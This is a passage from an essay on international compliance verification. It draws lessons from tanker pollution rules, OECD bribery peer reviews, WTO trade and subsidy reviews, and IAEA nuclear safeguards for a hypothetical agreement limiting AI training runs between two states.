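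Some of the equipment also partly paid for itself. *Crude Oil Washing Implementation and Operating Procedures*, by Barker and Allsop of BP Shipping, says that crude oil washing became standard practice on very large tankers because it reduced the time crews spent washing tanks with water. It also prevented sludge from building up. A 1978 conference accepted it as an alternative to segregated ballast tanks on existing ships, so owners could keep the cargo space those tanks would have taken up. Owners of older tankers therefore had a commercial reason to comply, regardless of inspections. This explains less about compliance on tankers built from 1980 on, because their owners had to install segregated ballast tanks as well as, or instead of, crude oil washing equipment.

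The equipment rule also had a powerful sponsor, the United States. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, describes how leadership on the issue passed from the United Kingdom to the United States, which wanted stronger protection and had far more power to get it. By then governments had more than 15 years of experience with failed policies. American power could account for some of the compliance, but this explanation partly overlaps with Mitchell's, because the United States could use its power over a foreign tanker most easily when the ship was in an American port, where officials could check its equipment. In a companion article, Mitchell (1994) attributes the success to rules that took advantage of such differences in what states wanted and could do.

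Compliance with the equipment rule is also easier to measure, because anyone can count the tankers that have segregated tanks. Captains could discharge oil unseen, which made the discharge limit hard to enforce and also makes it hard to say how often they broke it. The gap Mitchell found is probably real, given how large he says it was, but the estimate for the equipment rule is bound to be more reliable than the one for the discharge limit.

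High compliance with the equipment rule did not end illegal discharges. An OECD report on what shipowners gain by breaking environmental rules cites an estimate that, in routine operations, ships of all kinds illegally release more than eight times as much oil each year as the *Exxon Valdez* spilled in 1989. Segregated tanks keep ballast water away from cargo oil, but they don't stop a crew from dumping oily engine-room waste.

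### Record books and annual returns

The regime's first source of information about discharges is the crew, which logs operations such as washing tanks and disposing of residue in an oil record book. This is self-reporting by the people with the most to hide, and a captain who dumps oil at night can leave it out. But inspectors can compare the book with the tanks. If it records no discharge and no delivery to shore, the residue should still be on board.

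Governments then report to IMO by 30 September each year, using the form in IMO's *Formats for a Mandatory Reporting System under MARPOL 73/78* (1996). The form covers illegal discharges and accidents, cases that coastal states have referred to flag states, complaints about reception facilities, and penalties. Port states also enter how many ships they boarded, how many had faulty certificates, record books or equipment, and what share complied. A state with nothing to report must file a nil return, because IMO otherwise couldn't tell whether its waters were clean or it hadn't looked.

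Governments do not have to report discharges below 50 tons, a high threshold compared with the limit for a voyage. If the 100,000-ton tanker released 40 tons, that would be six times its limit, yet the government that discovered the discharge could leave it out of its report. A state could therefore file a correct report that gives IMO very little idea of how often tankers break the rule.

One return, for 2014, lists five incidents at the Israeli ports of Haifa and Eilat. Each involved less than a ton of oil or paint, and officials responded to all of them with fines or indictments. The sections for cases referred to flag states, the number of ships boarded and compliance rates are blank. The return also reports six penalties for illegal discharges, averaging about £4,200, and one of almost £15,000 for an oil record book violation. A heavier fine for a bad record than for a small spill makes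 some sense, because a false record can hide a much larger discharge.

The return describes in detail the incidents that the port dealt with, but it omits the totals that IMO would need to compare countries. One return is weak evidence of how most governments report, but it shows that a report can be incomplete even when an official takes the trouble to fill in the form. The low reporting rates that American auditors found across seven environmental treaties in 1990 suggest that many governments did less.

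### Why port inspections produce better records

Koremenos and Raustiala borrow two terms from research on how the US Congress supervises government agencies. In a "police patrol," an authority regularly searches for violations, while in a "fire alarm" system it waits for someone affected to complain. Port inspections are patrols, but they are carried out by many national authorities rather than one international body.

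In Europe and the North Atlantic, these authorities work together under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, or Paris MoU. It has 28 member authorities, including Canada's, though it suspended Russia in May 2022. According to its annual report for 2025, *Port State Control*, the authorities inspected ships 16,474 times that year, about 45 times a day. They found deficiencies in 9,879 of those inspections, detained ships 688 times and banned 19 ships from the region's ports.

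Inspectors enter their results in a shared database that the European Maritime Safety Agency runs. The members use it to choose which ships to inspect next, so a Spanish inspector can use what a Dutch colleague found on the same ship a month earlier. Members can also compare detention rates by flag. Between 2023 and 2025, inspectors detained ships flying Norway's flag in 23 of 1,742 inspections (1.3 percent) and ships flying Cameroon's flag in 44 of 138 (32 percent).

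An annual return to IMO has no such use for the ministry official who fills it in. The official has to collect figures from several ports and convert them to IMO's format, and any benefit is a global statistic that arrives much later. The regional database meets both of Mitchell's conditions for reporting, incentive and capacity. The inspector has already seen the ship, has to record the visit anyway, and belongs to an authority that uses the records every day. Other members can also notice when a port's entries stop.

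IMO eventually gets some of this information because the European agency shares the inspection data with it. The US Coast Guard, the Paris MoU and its Asia-Pacific counterpart have also submitted joint reports to IMO on poorly performing flag states. So a central body may learn more from records that officials keep for their own use than from a reporting form designed for it.

The figures don't give a compliance rate for oil, because inspectors also check safety and working conditions. The five most common groups of deficiencies in 2025 were in areas such as fire protection, navigation and seafarers' health. Inspectors also choose ships partly by risk, so the 4.18 percent detention rate, up from 4.03 percent in 2024, may overstate the problems on an average ship.

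### Auditing the governments

Port inspections catch substandard ships, but they don't show why a flag state keeps letting them sail. IMO separately conducts mandatory audits of how its member states carry out their duties under the shipping treaties. *Analysis of consolidated audit summary reports (CASR)* covers 82 audits from 2016 to 2022. The first round of analysis identified five areas of recurring shortcomings and four main groups of underlying causes. The *Seventh Consolidated Audit Summary Report* adds lessons from a further group of audits.

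IMO conducts roughly a dozen audits a year, too few to catch a captain who dumped oil last week. It can use them to check whether a government has the laws and staff to deal with such a captain. Under the agreement between states A and B, A could use a similar audit to learn whether B's officials can find out what developers are training, but not whether B is telling the truth.

The audits have some practical effect because ports take them into account. Under the Paris MoU, a ship can qualify as low risk only if its flag state is on the group's list of good performers and has submitted evidence of an IMO audit. A government that avoids the audit therefore puts its own shipowners at a disadvantage, and they are likely to complain.

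### Ships that stay out of port

All this depends on ships coming into port. In its 2025 report, the Paris MoU warns that it is increasingly dealing with ships that operate outside legitimate oversight. Such ships may be substandard, and they pass through members' coastal waters without calling at a port, so inspectors never board them. It also reports a rise in "false flags" and fraudulent certificates, which undermine the records used to choose which ships to inspect.

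These ships weaken the equipment rule's main strength, which is that an inspector on board can easily see when a ballast tank is missing. From a patrol aircraft, a missing tank is no easier to see than the oil content of a discharge. The inspection figures may be correct for every ship inspected but still leave out the ships most likely to be breaking the rules. The detention rate could even fall because the worst ships had stopped coming to ports where they would be inspected.

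Suspending Russia probably made the gap larger. Russia exports a great deal of oil by sea, and it is inspectors at loading ports who can tell from a ship's clean tanks that the crew has dumped its residue. Other members no longer receive the findings of inspectors at Russian ports in the same way. Governments suspended Russia for reasons unrelated to tank washing, but a monitoring system that relies on cooperation among ports loses information when that cooperation ends.

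### Choosing a rule that someone can and will check

The tanker case suggests that negotiators should consider who will notice a violation before they decide what to prohibit. Discharge limits were cheaper than the equipment rule and, in theory, protected the sea just as well, but those who could see a violation often had no reason to act. Others had a reason but often couldn't see the violation or had to leave the prosecution to someone else. Port officials enforced the equipment rule. Some of them worked for governments that badly wanted clean beaches, and all of them could stop a ship from leaving.

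In the agreement between states A and B, the ceiling on training runs resembles a discharge limit. The developer decides whether to comply each time it starts a run, and A sees at most a building that is drawing power. A rule about something more visible, such as the location of large stocks of chips, would be closer to the equipment rule. But a rule must also constrain what developers do, and segregated tanks worked because they physically kept the water out of the oil. A requirement that every developer publish a safety policy would be very easy to check, but a developer could obey it without changing anything else it does.

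A would also need an equivalent of the port, where B's developers have to come and A can turn them away. A's own market might serve this purpose. If B's developers want to sell their models in A, A can demand evidence of how they trained and tested a model before allowing its sale, much as a port can hold a tanker that lacks the right tanks. But A's officials would never see a model that a developer in B keeps for its own use, just as some tankers now sail past Europe without stopping.

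## Peer review among governments: the OECD and the WTO

IMO's audits check whether a flag state has the laws and officials to deal with a captain who dumps oil. The OECD's peer reviews examine governments in a similar way on many other subjects. It conducted dozens of these reviews a year in the early 2000s, according to Pagani. One of its review groups looks at how governments deal with companies that bribe foreign officials. That group is a useful model for the inner layer of an AI agreement, in which B's government has to find out what B's developers are doing and act on it.

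### The steps of an OECD review

The OECD's *L'examen par les pairs* (2003) explains that peer review can cover almost any public policy, including education, health, energy and the environment. Some reviews compare a country's conduct with internationally agreed policies, and others with legally binding rules.

Suppose the OECD reviewed how B supervises its AI developers. The secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, would start by sending B a questionnaire. The questions might include which law requires developers to report large training runs, how many officials read the reports and how often anyone has paid a fine. B's ministries would answer, and the secretariat would compare the answers with B's published laws, its statistics and any earlier reviews.

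A small team of secretariat staff and examiners (officials from two or three other member states) would then visit B's capital. They would question the ministries and probably also meet companies, trade unions and academics. Afterwards the secretariat would draft a report and give B a chance to correct factual errors.

The draft would go to a committee of all the members. The examiners would lead the questioning, B's delegation would answer, and any other member could join in. The committee would then settle the wording, adopt the report with its recommendations and normally publish it. A year or two later, B would have to tell the committee what it had done about the recommendations.

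Most of the facts in a peer review come from the country being reviewed. The examiners can't search an office or force anyone to testify, but they can notice that two ministries have given different answers, or that the country has a reporting law and nobody to enforce it. They are often good at this because they do similar work at home and know where such systems tend to fail.

### How the bribery group reviews a country

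A company that bribes foreign officials can win contracts from competitors that don't, so a government that prosecutes its own exporters for bribery puts them at a disadvantage unless other governments do the same. US law has restricted such bribes since 1977, while many European governments tolerated them and even encouraged them through the tax system (Jongen 2021, *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms*). After years of American lobbying, governments agreed on the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which has been in force since 1999 and requires them to make foreign bribery a crime.

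The Working Group on Bribery, made up of officials from the 46 parties, monitors the convention. Many of these officials are prosecutors or work for justice ministries, and few are diplomats. The group reviews each country in phases:

- Phase 1 examines whether the country's laws meet the convention's requirements. The group works from questionnaires and does not visit.
- Phase 2 examines how the country applies those laws. Experts from two other countries lead the review, with help from the secretariat, and spend about a week in the country.
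- Phase 3 concentrates on enforcement, meaning whether the authorities investigate allegations and punish companies. It also includes a visit but is shorter and narrower.
- Phase 4, which began in 2016, continues with enforcement and adds issues common to many countries or specific to the one under review.

Most reviews of anti-corruption agreements cover only what Jongen calls implementation, which is whether a state has adopted the necessary rules and institutions. The bribery group also reviews compliance, which here means whether the state opens investigations, brings cases and imposes penalties. For example, B could have an excellent law on training runs but never question any developer about its runs. B would do well in a review of implementation, but reviewers checking compliance would look for actual cases.

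During visits, the examiners also hear from civil society groups, companies and academics. These outsiders have no formal part in the review and don't attend the group's meetings, but they can tell the examiners what a ministry has left out. So the reviewed government doesn't entirely control what the examiners hear, although it still holds most of the case files.

The group adopts its reports by "consensus minus one," so the reviewed country can't veto the findings or recommendations, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*. The country can still argue about the wording, and one delegate told Jongen that delegates sometimes spend longer negotiating the press release than the report. The group publishes every report.

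A country can't move on to the next phase until it has dealt adequately with the recommendations from the last one. If its performance is poor, the group can make it repeat an evaluation, even twice. Delegates dread this, because a repeat takes up many officials' time in several ministries. The group can also write to the responsible minister, send a high-level mission or issue a critical press statement, often translated into the local language. Between reviews, it asks countries for updates at its quarterly meetings, and delegates can question one another about specific allegations that a country has not acted on.

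Russia remains under review even though the OECD suspended its participation in the group's other work in April 2022. The Paris MoU lost a source of information on ships when it suspended Russia, whereas the OECD kept at least a formal right to ask Russia questions, though it may not get useful answers.

### The United Kingdom and BAE

The group's best-known dispute began in December 2006, when Britain's Serious Fraud Office stopped investigating payments linked to BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia. The government said continuing would endanger national security, because Saudi Arabia might stop cooperating against terrorism. Article 5 of the convention says that a country's economic interests and its relations with other states must not influence decisions to investigate or prosecute, but it doesn't mention national security. Britain therefore argued it had kept to the convention, while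 critics thought a threat from a foreign government was the kind of pressure the article was meant to exclude.

The working group couldn't reopen the investigation or obtain the files. In early 2007 it expressed serious concern and ordered a supplementary review, which included a visit to London in 2008. That summer Britain's highest court ruled that the fraud office had acted lawfully. In its October 2008 report, the group concentrated on weaknesses in British law that made it hard to convict a company of bribery. It warned that business partners and development banks might need to take extra care when dealing with British companies.

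Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010, and it came into force in July 2011. It made companies liable for failing to prevent bribery, which addressed one of the group's main complaints. Jongen reports that the group threatened to blacklist British companies, and attributes the overhaul to this threat. But the newspaper article she cites dates from January 2011, nine months after Parliament passed the act, when the government was delaying its start. That threat may have hurried the act into force, but it can't have caused Parliament to pass it, and the group's 2008 warning is a more likely cause.

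Jongen's *The authority of peer reviews among states in the global governance of corruption* (2018) also credits the group, citing a work by Mark Pieth for the claim that it mobilized support for the act. Pieth used to chair the group, so he knew the events well but had an interest in giving it credit. The scandal itself also put pressure on the government, and the review probably helped by providing a detailed list of legal defects that was ready when ministers wanted to act. Jongen considers this one of the method's strengths, and one delegate told her that the thing to do was to "hope for a large foreign bribery scandal."

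Britain improved its law, but the review didn't establish what BAE had paid or to whom. In 2010 the company settled with American and British prosecutors, who had powers the examiners lacked. It pleaded guilty in the United States to making false statements and in Britain to an accounting offense, but not to bribery.

### Enforcement since 1999

By the end of 2024, the parties had punished at least 752 people and 315 companies for foreign bribery through criminal proceedings, and had imposed another 201 civil or administrative sanctions (OECD, *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting international corruption*, 2026). A later OECD brief extends the data to the end of 2025. The parties imposed about 30 criminal sanctions a year on individuals from 1999 to 2021, but only about 22 a year from 2022 to 2024. Most of the recent growth has been in cases against companies,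 probably because more prosecutors now settle them without a trial.

Sixteen of the 46 parties have never reported a sanction. According to an earlier OECD publication cited by Jongen, 21 of 44 had never concluded a case. The two measures differ slightly, but they suggest that some governments have started to enforce the law after years of review and that about a third still haven't punished anyone.

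A country that has sanctioned no one for bribery might have honest exporters or few exporters. Its prosecutors might be short of money or under instructions to pursue other cases. The examiners can ask which explanation is right, but nobody has a reliable count of bribes paid to compare with the number of convictions. The examiners can judge a government's effort more easily than how much bribery it misses.

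The group's review of Belgium shows that peer review can find gaps in enforcement that a reading of the country's laws would miss. Since its previous review in 2013, Belgium had made companies easier to prosecute, given prosecutors more time to bring cases and introduced protection for whistleblowers. Yet over the same period its courts convicted five people and no company faced sanctions, according to Belga's report on the OECD's findings, *OECD: Belgium must strengthen fight against foreign bribery*.

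There is some evidence that the convention changes how companies behave. Jongen describes a survey experiment in Vietnam by Jensen and Malesky, which found that multinationals subject to the convention reduced their bribery compared with multinationals from countries outside it. The result covers only one host country and doesn't separate the effect of the reviews from that of the laws.

The group can also do little when a powerful member changes its mind. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in most enforcement of the American foreign bribery law. The Justice Department effectively lifted the pause in June, as Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) reports, and later that year it settled with two companies, charged a third and won two trials. But it had also dropped about half of its open investigations, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Under its new guidelines,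 prosecutors should focus on cases that involve American economic and national security interests, which is hard to reconcile with Article 5. Other delegates can object in Paris, but they can't make American prosecutors take up the abandoned cases. A country whose companies compete with American ones now has less reason to be strict.

### What participating officials think

Researchers have difficulty telling whether a peer review caused a reform, because the government might have planned it anyway and several bodies may have recommended it. They have therefore often asked the participants. In *The Authority of Peer Reviews Among States*, Carraro, Conzelmann and colleagues studied reviews at the UN, the OECD, the WTO and the Council of Europe, focusing on whether participants accept their purpose and procedures. Jongen, a member of the same research team, studied the bribery group in more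 detail. In 2015 she sent a survey to 192 national delegates and OECD staff, of whom 74 replied, and between 2014 and 2020 she conducted 17 interviews.

Among those who answered the relevant questions, 84 percent agreed that without the group it would be difficult to learn about other countries' policies in this field. About 76 percent thought it created pressure between states to a large extent or completely, but only 51 percent thought the same of public pressure. Nine in ten delegates felt under pressure to carry out the recommendations their country had received. Almost 70 percent thought the group did well at helping countries learn from one another.

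Among people who had sat through the meetings and read the reports, a substantial minority (some 28 percent) thought the peer review gave an accurate picture of the reviewed states only to a limited extent.

Fewer than 40 percent of the officials replied to the survey, and people who take part in a review may be inclined to think it worthwhile, so their doubts are more convincing than their praise. In the interviews, they said that the pressure often went no further than themselves. A delegate from a justice ministry might return from Paris eager to change the law and find that the finance ministry had barely heard of the group. Others said that their governments didn't treat foreign bribery as a priority, and one had told the government about a bad report and found that hardly anyone cared. Delegates also mentioned shortages of money and staff, but Jongen points out that these often reflect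 a political choice. She concludes that the group succeeds in informing governments and putting pressure on them, but that its effect on compliance depends largely on political will.

Her 2018 article compares the bribery group with two other anti-corruption reviews, one run by the Council of Europe and one under a UN convention. It draws on 45 interviews and a survey answered by 272 of 558 officials. The scores in the table are averages on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is the most favorable.

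| | OECD bribery group | Council of Europe | UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| States under review at the time | 43 | 49 | 183 |
| Country visit | Yes, from Phase 2 | Yes | Optional |
| Can the reviewed state block the report? | No | No | In principle, yes |
| Do the other members discuss each report? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publication of the full report | Always | If the state agrees | If the state agrees |
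| Pressure between states | 2.92 | 2.69 | 2.30 |
| Accuracy | 2.96 | 3.07 | 2.68 |
| Freedom from political bias | 2.44 | 2.97 | 2.60 |

The UN review, which gives the reviewed state the most control, scored lowest on pressure and accuracy. One interviewee said that its meetings consisted of countries reading out statements. The three reviews differ in so many ways that the survey can't show which feature matters most, and the differences in accuracy are fairly small. Still, letting a state choose whom the examiners meet probably affects what they learn.

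The bribery group did worst on political bias. Delegates told Jongen that friendly countries, neighbors and trading partners protected one another from awkward recommendations, and several admitted to doing it themselves. Others pushed for tough recommendations, because a country that has received one doesn't want the next country to escape it.

Officials trusted one another about equally in all three groups, although Jongen had expected more trust in the smaller ones. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a review of AI policy to include countries that aren't allies. But the delegates were mostly discussing corruption laws, and they might trust one another less if the subject were a military rival's computing capacity.

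Publicity is another point of disagreement. The bribery group meets in private so that delegates will speak frankly, and publishes the result. Carraro and Jongen, in *Leaving the Doors Open or Keeping them Closed?*, note that several scholars see drawbacks in transparency, even though public bodies often use it to increase their legitimacy. The Council of Europe's review ranked as the most authoritative of the three overall, although it lets governments decide whether to publish the full report.

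### Trade Policy Reviews at the WTO

The WTO's members also examine one another, but they have kept these reviews separate from enforcement. Annex 3 of the WTO's founding agreement sets up Trade Policy Reviews, which cover all of a member's trade policy. A member's share of world trade determines how often it is reviewed. The four largest traders, counting the European Union as one, are reviewed every three years, the next 16 every five years, and the rest every seven, though the least developed countries may have a longer interval. Until 2019 the intervals were two, four and six years.

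Each review starts from two reports. The government under review writes one, which is usually a short defense of its policies. The secretariat writes a much longer and more detailed one on its own responsibility. The secretariat asks the government for information and checks facts with it, but also uses other sources. The other members read both reports and send written questions, and a large economy may receive more than a thousand. The government answers in writing and at a meeting of all the members, and the WTO publishes the reports and the minutes.

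Two reports are useful because a reader can see where they differ. If B's government described its support for chip makers as modest research funding and the secretariat listed a dozen tax breaks and cheap loans, other members would know what to ask about.

Under Annex 3, the reviews are not meant to serve as a basis for enforcing specific obligations or settling disputes, or to impose new commitments on members. A government can therefore explain a doubtful policy without the review becoming a legal proceeding. A member that thinks the policy is illegal must bring a separate complaint and assemble its own evidence, though it can use the review to decide where to look.

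This arrangement may make the discussion tamer. Jongen cites research by Karlas and Parízek which found that Trade Policy Reviews, where members interact less than in the bribery group, produce less critical evaluations and more irrelevant remarks. But WTO members can manage with a polite review because their exporters, Dai's low-cost monitors in trade, watch foreign markets anyway. An agreement on hidden training runs would have no exporters to do this monitoring.

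### The duty to notify subsidies

Exporters are less useful for detecting subsidies. A company may notice a foreign rival's suspiciously low prices without knowing whether a government is paying for them. The WTO's agreement on subsidies therefore requires each member to report its own. The report should give each subsidy's form, purpose, amount and duration, along with figures that let others estimate its effect on trade. A member with nothing to report must say so in writing, like a state that files a nil return with IMO.

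Compliance with the WTO's subsidy reporting rules is poor. Since the late 2010s, about half or more of the members have typically still filed nothing for the current round months after the deadline. Some are small countries with few subsidies and few officials, so their missing reports matter little, but others have plenty to report. Notifying a subsidy doesn't count as admitting that it is illegal, but it does make it easier for rivals to find, so the members with the most questionable subsidies have the strongest reason to leave them out.

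Members that report their subsidies late face mild consequences. The committee on subsidies names them, and other governments ask them questions. Any member can also report a subsidy that another has failed to notify, a step called counter-notification. In 2011 the United States did this for nearly 200 Chinese programs and about 50 Indian ones. Most members don't have the staff to find that many programs in another country's laws and budgets. In 2018 the United States, the European Union, Japan and others proposed penalties for members that fall far behind, such as losing the right to chair WTO bodies, but developing countries strongly resisted the proposal.

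Counter-notification lets a state check whether a rival's reports are complete. It works where a subsidy has left traces in public documents, but a state that paid for a secret training run out of a classified budget would leave few traces for anyone to report.

### When a bad review costs money

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) also uses peer review, but a country that does badly can lose business with foreign banks. The FATF sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and teams of experts from other countries assess whether a country has the right laws and whether they work in practice. If the weaknesses are serious, the FATF may put the country on its public "grey list," and it calls for countermeasures against the few countries on its "black list." Foreign banks then scrutinize payments to and from a listed country more closely, and some stop doing business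 there. The losses fall on companies and the finance ministry, which the bribery group's delegates struggle to interest. Because banks impose much of the penalty to protect themselves, other governments don't have to agree on sanctions each time. For AI, the equivalent might be chip suppliers or cloud companies dealing more cautiously with a country after a bad review. This would have little effect on a country that makes its own chips, and the threat of such losses would also give governments more reason to hide problems from the examiners.

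### What the examiners would learn about B

A review of B modeled on the bribery group's reviews would be good at finding gaps in B's supervision. The examiners could discover that B's law covers models on sale but not models that companies use internally, or that the responsible office has four employees. They could ask why the office has never requested a training log. Developers, former employees and academics could tell them whether companies take the rules seriously. Officials from countries with better systems could explain how their systems work, which would help if B's government were willing but inexperienced.

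Peer review can also help settle what a rule means. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, pauses, and then trains the same model with another 4 × 10²⁵. Each stage is below the 10²⁶ threshold for giving notice, but the total is above it. The treaty might not say whether this counts as one run. If the parties discuss such cases in every review, they can agree on an answer before an honest difference of interpretation looks like cheating. The argument over national security in the BAE case shows how important a point that the drafters left open can become.

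The examiners would be much less useful for finding an undeclared run, whether the developer had hidden it from B's government or the government was hiding it from the examiners. The bribery group partly gets around this problem because it learns of allegations from newspapers, prosecutors in other countries and competitors who lost a contract, and can then ask a government what it has done about a particular case. Examiners of AI policy would need similar leads, and developers' voluntary reports to the OECD or joint tests by national AI institutes might supply a few.

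Peer review is also difficult if the agreement has only two parties, A and B. When B is reviewed under consensus minus one, it has no vote on its own report, so A alone decides what goes in it. If B did have a vote, it could block anything it disliked. A neutral secretariat could write the report, but that would move the arrangement toward independent monitoring. Peer review needs enough governments to outvote the reviewed state. They can't all be its rivals, and they must care enough about the subject to send people who understand it.

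## Nuclear safeguards: checking that declarations are correct and complete

The IAEA counts nuclear material and searches for undeclared material, whereas peer reviewers wouldn't count B's chips or search for a hidden data center. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, every party except the five recognized nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and agrees to let the IAEA check its nuclear material. These checks, called safeguards, begin with self-reporting, in which each state declares what it has. IAEA inspectors then test the declaration.

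### From the operator's books to the IAEA

A company that runs a nuclear plant keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium. It divides the plant into areas, records the material that enters and leaves each one, and regularly measures how much is there. It sends the figures to a national authority, which checks them and compiles the state's reports to the IAEA. Under the standard agreement, the state must report a change in stock to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened.

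An AI agreement would need a similar national authority between the developers and the international body. The national nuclear authority can enter a company's plant, question its staff and withdraw its license. The IAEA can't fine a company, and it doesn't have to establish who took missing material or why. The state answers for its declaration whether the company deceived the government or the government took part. Under the same rule, B's government couldn't excuse a missing training run by blaming a developer.

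A competent national authority makes the IAEA's job easier. According to the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), the agency plans its work in a state by considering, among other things, whether the authority carries out its own inspections and how accurately the plants measure their material. Some states let plant operators attach the IAEA's electronic seals to shipments, so that an inspector doesn't have to travel for each one. But the authority can't replace IAEA inspectors, because its own government may be cheating.

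Argentina and Brazil, which both had secretive nuclear programs in the 1980s, set up a joint inspection agency in 1991. It sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, and the IAEA works alongside them. A and B could do the same with data centers if each were willing to let the other's experts inside.

The IAEA also checks declarations by comparing reports from both sides of a trade. When a plant in one country ships uranium to a plant in another, both report the transfer, so a buyer who wanted to hide a delivery would need the seller to hide it too. Chip makers and data centers could likewise report the same sale separately.

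### Significant quantities and material unaccounted for

Inspectors can't investigate every missing gram, so they need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded." For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses during manufacture.

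Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the difference between the amount the books imply and the amount the plant actually measures. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships 1,010. It should have 290 left, but it measures 284:

MUF = 300 + 1,000 − 1,010 − 284 = 6 kg

It's possible that nobody took the 6 kilograms, because every measurement has some error and plutonium sticks to pipes. Suppose the combined measurement errors have a standard deviation of 5 kilograms, and inspectors raise an alarm when the MUF is more than two standard deviations (10 kilograms) from zero. Even with nothing missing, they will raise an alarm in about 4.6 percent of years. If someone removes 8 kilograms, the chance of an alarm is only about 34 percent.

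If inspectors instead raised an alarm at 5 kilograms, they would notice the theft about 73 percent of the time, but they would also raise a false alarm in almost a third of the years when nothing was stolen. The same problem arose in the earlier example of A and B, where noise caused false alarms that made an agreement harder to keep.

Losses are even harder to detect at large plants. If a plant handles ten times as much plutonium with the same relative accuracy, the standard deviation is 50 kilograms. With the alarm set at two standard deviations, removing 8 kilograms, one bomb's worth, would raise the chance of an alarm from about 4.6 percent to 4.8 percent, so the books are almost useless for detecting such a loss. B's chip accounts have the same weakness, since a single undeclared run could go unnoticed in the total.

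Besides checking the accounting records, inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage halls, which show whether anyone has opened or moved a container since the last measurement. According to Nuclear Engineering International, this also means inspectors have to remeasure the material less often.

### A sample of 42 containers

In the MUF example, the thief did not falsify the records and relied on measurement error to hide the loss. A thief can also keep listing the stolen plutonium in the records, so that the accounts balance. Inspectors will then discover the theft only if they open the right containers.

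Suppose a store holds 200 containers, each with 0.8 kilograms of plutonium. To steal a significant quantity of 8 kilograms, the operator has to empty 10 of them. Inspectors don't know which 10, so they choose containers at random. If they check n of the 200, each falsified container escapes with a probability of about 1 − n/200, and all 10 escape with a probability of about (1 − n/200)¹⁰. The inspectors accept a 10 percent chance of missing them all:

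(1 − n/200)¹⁰ = 0.1

n = 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)) ≈ 41.1

They round up and check 42 containers. The general formula, which the IAEA gives in its glossary, is

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

where N is the number of items, b the accepted chance of missing every falsified item, and d the number of items a cheater would have to falsify to get the amount in question.

The formula is an approximation, because drawing one container slightly changes the odds for the next. An exact calculation gives 41 containers. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* reports that the exact method never reduces the sample by more than three items in cases relevant to safeguards.

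The operator could instead take half the plutonium from each of 20 containers. The formula then gives a sample of only 22 containers, but inspectors would have to tell a half-empty container from a full one. If the operator took 5 percent from each of the 200 containers, a sufficiently precise instrument could detect the theft by measuring any one of them. Portable radiation instruments have an uncertainty of 1 to 10 percent, so they might miss it. Laboratory analysis has an uncertainty of 0.1 to 1 percent, so it should detect it. Inspectors therefore check some containers quickly and send material from a few others to a laboratory.

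The same arithmetic could help check B's computing records. Suppose B declares 1,000 clusters of 1,000 chips each, and a forbidden run needs 10 of those clusters for most of a year. A monitor would have to audit 206 clusters to have a 90 percent chance of choosing at least one of the 10. But plutonium taken from a container is still missing when the inspector arrives, whereas a chip used for a forbidden run last month may be doing permitted work today. The monitor would need logs that the operator couldn't rewrite, or some other trace of what the chip had done.

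The calculation also assumes that the state has only the 200 declared containers. Suppose it has another 50 at a secret plant. The inspectors choose their sample from the declared list, so they have no chance of finding anything at the secret plant. Checking all 200 declared containers would raise their chance of finding a falsified one from about 90 percent to 100 percent, but would still not reveal the plant.

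### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq showed in 1991 how much a state could hide this way. It had joined the NPT, and inspectors had regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret program to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research center that IAEA inspectors had been visiting for years, but they had checked only the buildings where Iraq said it kept nuclear material.

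The IAEA already had some legal basis for looking beyond declared sites, because the standard safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not. In practice, it had concentrated on declared sites because states wanted inspections to interfere as little as possible with their industries and inspectors had few ways of knowing where else to look.

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in 1992, North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, in a single operation. Inspectors took samples at the declared site and found that the plutonium and the waste didn't match that account. Their composition suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite images also showed what looked like two undeclared waste sites.

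In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of the two sites, and North Korea refused. It announced that it would leave the NPT, suspended that decision, and then announced its withdrawal again on 10 January 2003, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026). The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return among the agency's priorities.

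The North Korean case was a partial success for the inspectors. They could not establish how much plutonium the country had made, but they learned from evidence at a declared site that the declaration was incomplete. In Iraq, by contrast, inspectors got into the undeclared buildings only after the country had lost a war.

### Searching beyond the declaration

In 1993 the IAEA began a program to get better at checking whether states' declarations were complete. It could introduce some measures under its existing agreements, but others needed new consent from states.

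Environmental sampling was one of the most useful additions to nuclear safeguards. Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample* describes how an inspector wipes a cotton cloth over a surface and a laboratory examines the dust. Uranium particles a thousandth of a millimeter across can settle on walls and equipment, and the mix of isotopes in a single particle shows how enriched it is. If a plant has declared enrichment to 5 percent and a particle comes from uranium enriched to 60 percent, the operator needs to explain the discrepancy. Inspectors work in pairs and use kits assembled in a clean room, because a particle carried from a previous site could lead to a false accusation.

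In August 2003, according to CNN, inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at an electrical plant in Iran. Such traces don't prove that the enrichment happened there. Iran said the traces came from imported equipment, and much of the later evidence supported this. But inspectors could then ask who had supplied the equipment and why Iran hadn't declared the work.

The IAEA also began using commercial satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and information from governments, which may include intelligence that the agency must keep secret. A satellite image of a new building with an unusually large power supply proves little, but inspectors can use it to decide where to ask for access.

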